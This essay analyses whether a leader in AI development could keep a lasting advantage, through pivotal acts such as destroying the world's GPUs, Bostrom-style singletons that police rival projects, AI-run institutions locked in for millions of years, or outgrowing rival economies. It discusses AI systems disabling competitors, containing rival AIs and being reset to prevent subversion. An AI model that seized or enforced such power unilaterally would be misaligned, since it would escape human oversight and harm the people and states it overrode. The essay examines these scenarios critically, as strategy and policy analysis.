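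The person who gave these figures thought it would actually take decades. The halving rate comes from a period when GPUs were improving and researchers could use them to test many ideas. Progress depends more on the number of experiments than on the number of years, so researchers with much slower machines would also learn more slowly. Chip factories get more expensive with each generation, and investors might stop paying for new ones. These are rough numbers from a forum argument, but the reasoning suggests that even an imperfect barrier could hold rivals back for a long time. The same person thought it unreasonable to demand that a pivotal act guarantee safety until the sun becomes a red giant, since nobody asks that of any other solution.

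### Keeping control of the machinery

The barrier also has to survive opposition from the governments whose property it destroys. One participant asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government to back the team, since otherwise the nearest authorities would arrest its members and force them to use the AI for something else. He answered that an AI able to find and destroy GPUs everywhere could probably destroy other things too, or make a credible show of being able to. That might well protect the team, but the barrier would then last partly because governments feared what else the machinery could do. The team would hold at least reserve power, which would become a standing threat if the team openly stated what the machinery could do.

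Yudkowsky didn't claim to have solved this problem. He saw no realistic way for the world to reach that position, and he didn't expect the owners of the big AI laboratories or their governments to knowingly agree to a pivotal act. He found it easiest to imagine an isolated team inside the AI company DeepMind, or an emergency pact between DeepMind's head and the government of Singapore. The questioner doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger states would be very tempted to seize the AI and Singapore would already be under enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for helping to destroy other people's property. Someone else replied that Singapore would be a much less attractive target if its ally could find and melt anything it chose.

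Yudkowsky counts whatever the actor has to do to "prevent things from falling over immediately afterwards" as part of the difficulty of a pivotal act. This is sensible, because an act whose results soon collapse has failed, but it means that the "act" may include years of defending the result. A large state with its own nuclear weapons, as the leader in the scenario might be, can't be arrested, so the danger of seizure is much smaller. Its rivals could still attack it, and its own government might want to use the machinery for other purposes.

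### Why a weak act may not exist

The barrier would be most useful if a team could build it with an AI too limited to be dangerous. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky claims that this is impossible because there are no "pivotal weak" acts, meaning acts that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform and that would still prevent any other AI from destroying the world a year later. For example, using a chatbot to improve public debate might be worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop a careless company from catching up six months later.

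Yudkowsky starts from the fact that nobody has stopped dangerous AI projects so far. People who want to stop them face opponents who are about as capable and don't want to be stopped. Those trying to stop the projects would therefore need an AI that could find solutions they couldn't find themselves. That skill is hard to confine to one task. He compares it to driving, where a program that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

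Training makes the problem worse. AI systems usually learn from enormous numbers of attempts, but developers could not let a system fail a thousand times at burning all the GPUs in the world, because people would notice. They would have to train it on small, safe tasks and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to a huge and dangerous one. MIRI's summary of the 2021 dialogue likewise says the problem is difficult because every workable act seems to require a very powerful system.

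If this is right, an AI that could safely maintain the barrier might be about as hard to align with its makers' intentions as a general AI. In that case, a team that built one would already have solved most of the problem that the barrier was supposed to give it time to solve. Some of the problem would remain, because getting an AI to destroy GPUs without killing anyone doesn't require deciding what a superintelligence should ultimately do with the world.

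When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, Ngo was more hopeful about narrow systems, which do one kind of work well without a general understanding of the world. He expected people to find increasingly clever ways of using them in research. He also argued that such systems would do better science than a person of low intelligence before anyone built AGI, so it would be odd if their limit fell in the narrow range between that person and Einstein. Yudkowsky thought the limit probably fell below both, because inventing a radically new technology means forming new concepts and asking new questions in areas where real tests are expensive and training examples are too few. He asked why a system powerful enough to do this wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans and itself.

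Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't rule out a machine that did science by thinking ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute, though it would greatly surprise him. Ngo said that going through the steps of such an invention made Yudkowsky's position more compelling. Language models have since become much better at mathematics and science, which lends some support to Ngo's optimism about how far training can go. But the best of them are general systems that can also write software and find security flaws, so they are poor evidence that a powerful AI can stay narrow.

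Yudkowsky's argument seems weakest in assuming that an AI no smarter than people would add nothing. Such an AI could do a lot of work that governments can't staff, such as checking every large shipment of chips. Ngo mentioned tracking or limiting computing power as a promising approach. He noted that workable plans for controlling nuclear weapons depended on detailed knowledge of uranium enrichment, and expected that learning more about AI would help in a similar way. But inspectors need access, which requires either force or, as in Critch's alternative to pivotal acts, wider cooperation. A weak AI could help enforce such limits once governments had accepted them.

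### Buying time for a further step

A pivotal act doesn't have to last forever if something better replaces it in time. This is the idea behind Yudkowsky's example of uploading fifty researchers and running the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Uploading them wouldn't itself save the world, because the copies would still have to work out how to align a superintelligence and might fail. He counts it as pivotal because it replaces a rushed race with almost unlimited time to think and check. The uploads also wouldn't exist without the act, whereas one more ordinary research project adds only a little to a large pool.

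Because the copies work so fast, a barrier against rivals doesn't have to last as long. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky expected only a few actors to have AGI for a period of between three months and two years. Three months would give each copy 2,500 years to work. The rebuilding objection is much weaker against a plan like this, because a rival that recovered at the end of year 1 would be 10,000 years of thinking behind.

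But the copies may need to train large AI systems to test their ideas. The computers outside would run no faster than before, so the copies could spend most of their centuries waiting for results. Once they have a safe design, somebody has to build it and deal with rivals who prefer their own. The new AI might prevent anyone from building a dangerous one, or the rivals might agree to adopt the design. Uploading therefore doesn't settle whether force must continue, which depends on how this later step is carried out.

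### Pressure from inside

Having no rivals left doesn't guarantee that the winners will take their time. One critic illustrated this with a scenario in which nearly everything goes right for the plan. A group of people have been making themselves more intelligent, and as a precaution they try each new method on only a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the danger from every competing project and keeps everyone calm and sane. If a majority votes to launch a final, all-powerful AI, the limited AI will launch it and carry out the group's chosen design without error. A majority can also take away a member's vote, in case one of the methods has bad side effects.

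The group already has a popular design for the final AI and plans to take its time studying it. Then the newest and cleverest members realise that their latest enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away the newest members' votes, and further enhancements will put people with yet other values in charge. The newest members therefore have a reason to get the existing design launched before anyone has studied it properly, and they may be good at persuading the rest. If the design has a hidden flaw, nobody can fix it after launch. The critic points out that a well-known proposal for such an AI went unchallenged for years, although it gave extra influence to people who wanted to hurt others.

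If the copies ran at Yudkowsky's figure of 10,000 times normal speed, a power struggle that lasted two years for them would take less than two hours in the outside world. People outside would have little chance to notice it, let alone step in.

In the critic's other example, which involves no uploads, ordinary people control the limited AI, and launching the final one takes two thirds of the vote in a referendum. A large majority favours one design, but a minority with different values grows every year. If the majority starts at 75% and loses one point a year, it falls below two thirds in the ninth year. It has at most eight years to study its design, even if the barrier against rivals would hold for a thousand. This is the commitment problem from Fearon's account of preventive war, arising within the winning side. The majority might wait willingly if it could trust the minority to respect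 its wishes later, but nobody can enforce such a promise.

Neither story shows that a rush is likely. The critic allows that the newest members might confess and hope for the best, and the first scenario depends on many details all being true. The critic only meant to show that removing outside pressure isn't enough, and the referendum is a good example because nothing in it is exotic. Better rules would help in some cases. For instance, guaranteeing that no one could lose their vote would remove the newest members' fear of exclusion, but also the group's protection against an enhancement that went wrong.

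### What an act would have to achieve

To need no follow-up, a pivotal act would have to leave behind a system that keeps working without anyone choosing new targets, even as capable people try to get around it. The system would also have to be safe from everyone who wants to seize it or switch it off, including factions among its creators. If it only gains time, its creators have to use that time well, and whatever they build next has to meet the same requirements.

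None of the published examples discussed here both holds rivals back and clearly meets these conditions. If the chip factories were destroyed, rivals could recover within a generation. The GPU barrier succeeds if we assume that it prevents all new systems, but the proposed answer to evasion was that the actor could make further moves, and the proposed answer to seizure was that the machinery could threaten other targets. The uploaded researchers might succeed without attacking anybody, but someone would still have to put their results into practice. Yudkowsky's preferred act may do better, but he hasn't described it, so nobody can check.

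Arbital's example of making people much smarter probably comes closest to needing no follow-up. Once doctors everywhere knew how to do it, no government could easily take the knowledge back, and nobody would have to guard it. But the change would last because everyone could use the method, including the leader's rivals, so it wouldn't preserve the leader's advantage.

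## A singleton that rarely has to use force

In the seven-day scenario, a leader that became a singleton would stay in charge and could respond whenever something went wrong, so it would not have to find one act that keeps working by itself. If nobody could mount a serious challenge, it might go years without attacking or even threatening anyone. Bostrom has made the best-known case that such an order could last, and part of that case follows from how he defines "singleton".

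### What the definition settles

By definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, so it is true but uninformative to say that singletons are secure. Predicting that the leader will still be ahead in year 20 requires a reason to think it can acquire this ability and keep it.

Bostrom argues that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. This focus on security makes the claim more modest, since other countries could overtake the leader in medicine or shipbuilding as long as none of them could build AI that would endanger it.

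In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines a project that needs a year to get from AI as capable as a person to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches a "crossover point", where the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself and progress becomes much faster. If its nearest rival follows the same schedule but starts six months later, the leader reaches superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader could use those months to disable the competing projects and establish a singleton.

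In the online reading group that KatjaGrace ran on the book, AI researcher Paul Christiano saw little reason to expect AI to give anyone a decisive advantage without a rapid and unexpected jump in ability. He thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to war, which needs a lot of people and equipment, so a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. The leader in the scenario has already overcome part of this objection by winning the first week, but breaking into laboratories' computers is a much smaller task than policing every country that might build new ones.

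Bostrom writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in a way that lets it effectively prevent internal challenges. He doesn't argue that they will, and he notes that wider use of cryptography could make it harder for centralised singletons to form. He does think it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, partly because people have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international institutions. That trend is weak evidence that a singleton would last, since many very large empires have collapsed. It also doesn't suggest that whoever is ahead at a given moment is especially likely to form one.

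A better argument for stability comes from Bostrom's discussion of how capable a singleton has to be. He thinks a patient singleton that takes catastrophic risks seriously could get by with only today's technology if it faced no intelligent opposition. It could put off dangerous inventions, improve its institutions and examine each step before taking it. The AI that won the original victory would be obsolete by year 20 only if somebody else had a better one, so a leader that had really ended the competition could stop racing. But the argument assumes the hard part, that nobody opposes the leader.

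### How each kind of singleton would keep order

Bostrom's examples differ greatly in how much force they would need. The harshest, a world dictatorship, would probably begin with active force and then rely on a standing threat, with laws, police and penalties for anyone who organised against it. If resistance came to seem hopeless, the dictator might seldom have to punish anyone, but the threat would remain.

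A democratic world republic would have laws and police, so it too would rest on a standing threat of force, even if most of its citizens obeyed because they liked living there. A former rival that the leader forced to join would comply out of fear, at least at first, though its citizens' grandchildren might regard the republic as their own.

The example closest to rule without visible force is a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom suggests that people living under it might hardly notice it in daily life. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a short reference entry, describes an authority that allows many forms of organisation within strict limits. If the machine merely makes certain activities impossible, its enforcement is automatic denial.

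It is less clear how to describe the singleton's response when somebody tests its limits. In the reading group, Sebastian Hagen imagined a singleton that lets human development continue normally except where it would cause an existential catastrophe. Another participant asked whether such a machine would wage war on a secret project to build a hostile AI. Hagen replied that it would sabotage the project or contain the resulting AI, perhaps by interfering only with the hardware. With a large enough lead in computing power, it might not have to act before the project released its AI. He thought "police action" a better description than "war". But the machine would still have identified a particular group of people and chosen a way to stop them, as a government does when it uses active force. Most people would live without coercion because they would never want to do what the singleton forbids.

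The incentive to join Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favour each other, depends on how many have already adopted it. If one country in ten trades only with fellow followers, an outsider loses a tenth of its possible trading partners and may not care, but if nine in ten do, it has strong reasons to join whatever it thinks of the code. Like the export ban, this economic pressure does not fit anywhere on the five-step scale. Bostrom adds that people must be able to monitor and enforce compliance, so there may also be a standing threat, though from everyone who follows the code rather than from one government.

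Bostrom's least coercive example is a convergence of values among advanced cultures, which rests on consent and needs no enforcement while it lasts. However, it would end the leader's advantage along with the rivalry, because everyone would be pursuing the same ends. The moral code would have a similar effect if the leader also had to follow it. These two forms suggest that an order could survive with little or no force, but they don't show that one party could stay dominant within it.

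Bostrom includes mind control among the technologies that could make a singleton stable, and this exposes a gap in the scale. Someone whose rulers had altered their mind might prefer the order to any alternative and feel no fear. That person has consented by the wording of the fifth step, but hardly anyone would accept this as consent. Bostrom's book also imagines a milder case, in which a leader uses extremely effective propaganda about global unity to persuade other nations to disarm. He doubts there would be a cogent moral objection if the aim were to create a fair and representative world government. Either method could produce a very durable order without force, which is a reason not to treat the absence of coercion as proof that an order is acceptable.

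### The succession problem

The leader's government will change hands, and the new people may not want what the founders wanted. Such turnover has mattered most for totalitarian regimes. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the economist Bryan Caplan's view that past totalitarian regimes ended either when foreign powers defeated them in war or when new leaders relaxed the system.

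Caplan calls succession the key to longevity. In a 2005 Econlib post, he explains why totalitarian states have found it so hard to manage. A state that keeps its future leaders away from foreign ideas risks falling dangerously behind freer countries. If it lets them see how people live elsewhere, they may lose faith in the system they are supposed to inherit. A world government escapes this dilemma because there are no freer countries to fall behind or learn from. Caplan therefore sees great danger in both movement towards world government and any technology that helps solve the succession problem.

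Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could be such a technology. Human institutions lose track of their purposes because founders die, successors reinterpret their instructions and officials pursue their own interests. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals digitally, keep copies in many places and repair any that were damaged. Its AI systems wouldn't age, and it could replace a faulty one with an exact copy of a version it had already tested.

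Storage is cheap enough to protect data from random damage by keeping many copies. Suppose that each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of getting any given bit wrong, and that once a year the machines compare all the copies and reset each bit to the majority value. With three copies, a file of a billion bits would pick up about 3,000 errors in the first year. With fifteen copies, the chance of even one error in a million years would be less than one in 100,000.

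Bostrom's book describes similar precautions. He imagines employers running digital workers in sensitive jobs only for limited periods, then resetting them to an earlier, carefully vetted state so that they have no time to develop subversive plans. For self-copying space probes, he suggests proofreading the control software several times before each new probe runs it. He also expects an AI to avoid some of the disloyalty that troubles human organisations, because its parts needn't have preferences of their own that a rival could exploit with a bribe.

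Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it would be technologically feasible for such an institution to competently pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their conclusion depends on large conditions. The builders must know how to give an AI the goals they intend, or the institution will faithfully preserve goals they didn't intend. The institution must also start with enough power to defend itself. The paper assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, whereas the leader in the scenario has just attacked several of them. The mechanism could make the leader's supremacy last, but it doesn't explain how the leader would gain it.

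The founders must also decide who may change the goals. The arithmetic assumes that copies fail independently, but an official with authority to edit all fifteen can change them in an afternoon. If the president in year 20 has that authority, the succession problem returns, because whether the goals survive again depends on who becomes president. The founders could prevent this by letting nobody amend the goals, but their mistakes would then be permanent, as with a GPU barrier that nobody can unlock.

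*AGI and Lock-in* develops its argument much further than other writing on lock-in, though it is about machines that nobody has built. *What is lock-in?* cites Riedel's 2021 definition, under which values are locked in if there is an AGI singleton and its values don't change over time. This definition leaves open whether such a singleton will ever exist. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main discussion of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it.

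### Ways the order might still change

Even a perfectly stored goal has to be interpreted. Suppose the founders forbid private armies, and two centuries later a company owns a million construction robots that could easily carry weapons. Somebody has to decide whether the robots count as an army. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could preserve much more than a text, for instance by keeping digital copies of human minds and consulting them when questions come up. This seems a good answer for questions the founders would have understood, but it is less convincing for a question that takes years of new learning to grasp, because the copy that answers may no longer think as the founder did.

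The AI systems that guard the order have the same trouble with learning. They need to learn in order to recognise new threats, but what they learn might change how they act. Resetting them limits the change but erases their memories. Bostrom observes that it would be hard to write a book if one woke up each morning with no memory of the day before. It would also be hard to investigate a conspiracy that takes ten years to unfold. An institution could let some systems keep their memories and use freshly reset ones to check them. It is hard to judge from human experience so far whether such checks would hold for a million years.

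Before machines are in charge, the people in charge may also turn on each other. Bostrom gives the example of a hundred people who could take power together. Sixty of them might exclude the other forty, then thirty-five of those sixty might exclude the other twenty-five, and then twenty of those thirty-five might exclude the other fifteen. Since anyone could end up excluded, each person has a reason to respect the existing rules and not start the process. Bostrom notes that an AI that is a single agent wouldn't have this problem. The leader in the scenario is presumably a government made up of people, so it would have to get through this stage before it could benefit from the machines' loyalty.

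Settlers in space might escape a singleton's control altogether. On Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth isn't a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach, although several singletons could coexist if they were too far apart to affect each other. Colonies that are too distant to govern but could one day send something back are harder to deal with. An order would take at least a thousand years to reach a colony a thousand light-years away. In his book, Bostrom suggests giving the original goals to the machines that settle space, so that they need no further instructions.

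That works only for settlers whom the singleton itself sends. If a rival's ship left ten years earlier at half the speed of light, a pursuer travelling at 99% of light speed would need about ten years to catch it. If the rival could also travel at 99%, the pursuer would never catch it. The singleton would therefore have to control launches from the beginning. This may be feasible while spacecraft are large, rare and easy to see, but it adds to the list of things that nobody else may do.

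Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on a personal blog, objects that no agency could prevent every threat to its own existence. None could stop the universe from running out of usable energy, or prevent a natural collapse of the vacuum (a change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its way). The objection is correct about the wording of Bostrom's definition, but it hardly affects the leader's prospects against rivals. The post defines these threats as ones that no agency could bring about, which excludes rivals, and usable energy would run out long after year 20.

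### A bad order that nobody outside can correct

Bostrom himself gives the most serious reason to hope that such stability cannot be achieved. When one country adopts a ruinous system, its competitors may overtake it, or other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may leave, inventions from elsewhere may reach it, and the example of happier societies may encourage reform or revolution. None of this can happen if a single bad order covers the whole world. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. But those societies would exist only because the singleton allowed them to, so they might disappear just when people needed an alternative.

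Being able to emigrate matters even when the government isn't cruel. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't "vote with their feet", because there would be nowhere else to go. A government whose citizens can't leave also gets less warning that it is making them miserable.

In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admits that the figure involves a lot of guesswork. He also warns that turning to world government to deal with other global catastrophes could make this one more likely. A leader that disabled its rivals because it feared dangerous AI, and then stayed in control so that nobody could build any, would be a clear example of this.

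80,000 Hours thinks such outcomes are not particularly likely, because a regime trying to lock itself in would have to overcome serious technical obstacles and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. These obstacles are strongest before the regime becomes global. Afterwards, no outside countries would be left to resist, and the technical obstacles would also be much smaller if the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* worked. Citizens could still resist, and the strength of their resistance would depend on whether the rulers still needed their cooperation.

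The leader could reduce the risk by making fewer decisions permanent. It might impose just one rule, such as a ban on building certain kinds of AI, and leave taxes, borders and forms of government to everyone else. A flaw in that rule would do less damage than a flaw in a complete plan for civilisation. But a machine strong enough to enforce the rule against every state would probably be strong enough to enforce many others, so its subjects would need some assurance that nobody could add more rules.

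## Outgrowing rivals instead of disabling them

A leader could also outgrow its rivals while letting them rebuild whatever they like. Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he describes as speculative, that the country ahead in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone. But he thinks this would happen only if the country tried hard to stop others from copying its technology.

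In the seven-day scenario, this leader might be far enough ahead by year 5 to ignore the rival project that reappears then.

### Why a lead might grow

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. If the United States produces eight times as much as Britain today, it will still produce eight times as much in a century.

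AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into labour. A rich country today can build more factories but can't manufacture the workers to staff them. It could if AI did the mental work and robots did the physical work, and these new workers would help make more. Davidson expects growth rates to keep rising as a result, a pattern called superexponential growth. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, this part of his argument fails.

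The numbers that follow are this report's own illustration, though the equation is the one behind Davidson's graphs. Let each country's output Y grow according to

dY/dt = aY².

The growth rate is then aY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If a is 0.05 and output starts at 2 for the leader and 1 for the follower, the leader initially grows at 10% a year and the follower at 5%. With no trade or copying between them, each country's output after t years is its starting output Y₀ divided by (1 − aY₀t).

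| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 | 99% |

Under equal exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 2 to 1. The follower's output almost doubles here, so it isn't getting poorer. It is always ten years behind the leader, and reaches the leader's starting output of 2 in year 10. That ten-year lag amounts to one doubling of output at the start and nearly seven doublings by the end.

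Davidson's own example works the same way. A leader whose economy is 50% larger than a rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the rival.

The equation can't hold for long, because it gives the leader infinite output in year 10. It describes growth that accelerates until some limit stops it, and most of the divergence comes right at the end. A leader whose acceleration stopped in year 5 would be only three times as rich as its rival. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on growth becoming extremely fast. He finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, both mental labour and physical equipment could double in weeks.

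### Starting with more than half

Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow on its own, everyone else could form a trading bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

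He thinks a lead in AI might take the United States that far. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and a similar eightfold rise relative to everyone else would put the United States at about 70%. This precedent is weak because Britain took four centuries and never came near half, and a country with 1% of world output has much more room to grow eightfold than one with 25%. Britain also acquired an empire in those centuries, so it is a poor example of outgrowing others peacefully.

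An alliance could start closer to the threshold. Davidson's rough figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so by these figures losing any member would put the alliance below the threshold.

No country makes everything it needs. Chipmaking is spread across many countries, and if the United States cut off all trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a complete break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A bloc with most of the world's output would still have most of it afterwards, and if economies were doubling every year, it would recover in under two years. It could also use the threat of a break to negotiate trade on terms that preserved its lead.

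The winning bloc might then split. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone invited into the first bloc has reason to worry about being left out of the second. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country has less to fear because its government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. That may be true, but the government would be relying on its power over its own citizens.

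Davidson also considers whether one company could do this. In his example, the company has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of equipment. If the company's robots and factories doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI arrives, which would be far too slow, though he later came to think more advanced AI might shorten it enough. He still thinks the company would be unlikely to succeed, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene.

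### Copying

Davidson is least sure about the effect of rivals copying the leader's technology. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew faster than the United States partly by adopting technology others had already developed. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even the published graph of how performance rose with computing power made similar systems easier to build.

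To add copying to the illustration, suppose the follower closes a fraction d of the gap each year, on top of its own growth:

dY2/dt = aY2² + d(Y1 − Y2).

Let r be the follower's output divided by the leader's. Then

dr/dt = (1 − r)(d − aY1·r).

The term aY1 is the leader's growth rate. If d is fixed, the leader's growth rate eventually far exceeds it, and r falls towards zero. With d at 0.1, the follower's output rises from 50% of the leader's to about 56% between years 4 and 5, so a government that checked in year 5 would conclude that copying was working. The follower then drops to 36% in year 9 and 8% in year 9.9.

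The result is different if copying speeds up with the leader's growth. Let d = k·aY1. If k is below 1, the follower settles at a fraction k of the leader's output, however fast the leader grows. With k at 0.3, the follower has 31% of the leader's output in year 9.9, and the leader has about three quarters of the combined total. If k is 1 or more, the follower catches up completely.

For the leader to end up with 99% of the total, k has to be about 0.01. If the leader's economy is growing at 100% a year, that means copying can close no more than about 1% of the gap each year. This helps explain why Davidson thinks the leader would have to try so hard. Slowing copying a little would make the leader richer than its rival but wouldn't make the rival irrelevant.

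### Can spies keep pace?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) gave a reason to expect d to stay roughly fixed. He argued that in a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and successful spying would not speed up nearly as much, because people would still work in companies and governments much like today's. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its own bomb. In a world moving ten times faster, a four-year delay would be like a forty-year delay at the old pace.

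In his model, one project can also pull ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because each project uses all the public discoveries plus whatever it has kept to itself. The project with the largest private stock is ahead, and it stays ahead if it also adds to that stock fastest. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that some project would become able to gain a decisive advantage in this way. He reasoned that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier, and that in a much faster world, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as that 30-year lead. He said he was no historian and wasn't very confident.

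In a later discussion of his essay, Davidson applied the argument to whole economies. If the leader's progress ran at 100 times normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because once AI systems did the research, few people would know anything worth stealing.

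Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since someone copying a machine starts with clues that its inventor didn't have. The two sides were imagining different followers. Human engineers without advanced AI would copy at human speed, which is the case of fixed d. A country with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy at closer to the leader's pace. Whether the argument about spies works therefore depends on whether followers can get such AI in time.

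Rivals might buy the leader's AI. American AI companies would have much to gain from selling their systems to German manufacturers, who already have factories and skilled workers. The AI would teach those workers to build new robots in Germany. Rivals could also use distillation, which means training one AI on another's answers. Software can collect those answers far faster than a spy can copy blueprints. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, though Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants tighter restrictions on them, so its account isn't neutral.

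A leader could avoid much of this by keeping its best systems to itself. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. Kokotajlo expected investors or a government to support a leading project for about five years without sales. That seems plausible for one laboratory, but Davidson's route requires an entire economy to use the technology. Kokotajlo recalled that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, and that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out anyway. He took comfort in the fact that economies leak much more than AI projects do. That difference hurts a leader that wants to outgrow the world by filling it with new factories, because its technology would be spread across an economy.

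Even if followers can't get good AI quickly, they may get it eventually. Progress in software might level off while the new factories still had years of growth ahead, which would give rivals time to catch up. Kokotajlo doubted that such a pause would happen. He agreed that rivals would eventually catch up if the leader left them alone, but he thought a leader that foresaw a competitor in six months would look for weapons or political schemes to slow it down. So he defends the possibility of a decisive lead but doesn't claim that it would last without interference.

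### Telling a head start from a lasting advantage

A lead grows if the leader's gains compound faster than rivals can catch up, and fades if they don't. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models this contest. It distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary lead at the start, from a decisive economic advantage, in which feedback keeps widening the lead so that the follower's own policies can't restore the balance in time to matter. The size of a lead alone doesn't determine which kind it is.

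The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in AI quality, AI use, and the hardware available to run AI. Better AI gets used more, and the experience gained improves it further. The extra income pays for hardware. Imitation and similar forces gradually narrow each gap.

When hardware is plentiful, the lead can keep growing even if neither the quality gap nor the usage gap would last on its own. Suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own. Let β be how strongly wider use improves quality, and ρ how strongly quality increases use. The lead grows if β·ρ is greater than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so it fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 (a product of 0.01) and grows if both are 0.3 (a product of 0.09). The lead can also grow because better AI directly speeds up AI improvement, which is usually called an intelligence explosion.

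A hardware shortage slows the leader, because it can't use more AI than its chips can run. But if the leader uses its extra income to buy chips faster than the follower can, the shortage protects its lead.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen settings. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead faded. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was still growing at year 20, when the leader was on average only about 30% richer. Where investment adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62% but made almost no difference to how often the lead faded. This suggests that a longer head start makes a self-reinforcing lead larger but doesn't make a temporary one last.

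The "about half" shouldn't be read as a probability, because it depends on how often the model assumes that AI speeds up its own improvement. Sytsma chose the setting for this evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so roughly five runs in eight included it by assumption. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs did. For a reader who doubts that AI will accelerate its own development, the model is therefore evidence that overwhelming economic leads are rare.

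Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times as rich. The stronger of two strategies restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. At full strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier worked better. The model represents these measures as changes to its settings, and it isn't clear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would impose them.

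The equations behind these results are linear, so a growing gap can widen without limit. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size, much as r settles at k in the illustration above. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and stays under its owners' control, and it leaves out alliances and military responses. Sytsma says that such an economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can compel anyone.

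### Making the lead permanent

Growth has to slow eventually, and followers can then catch up even if they have copied nothing. If physical limits stop the leader in the first illustration at an output of 200, the follower, which trailed by a hundred to one in year 10, reaches the same level in year 19.9.

Davidson's second argument addresses this by pointing out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest could have vastly more energy than everyone else. He doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take 90% of the solar system's resources or only 60%. Other countries would see what was at stake and try to claim their share. But even dividing the resources in proportion to output could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that had 90% of world output when the claims were made would keep 90% of the resources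 even after its rivals had caught up technologically.

This fills a gap in the growth argument, but it also changes what the leader has to do. The leader can outgrow a rival just by building more, but to hold on to most of the solar system, it has to keep latecomers away from resources they could otherwise use.

### How much coercion this would take

Davidson says outgrowing the world requires no aggression, but he deliberately leaves out whether other countries would intervene. The route looks less peaceful once you account for secrecy, trade restrictions and defence.

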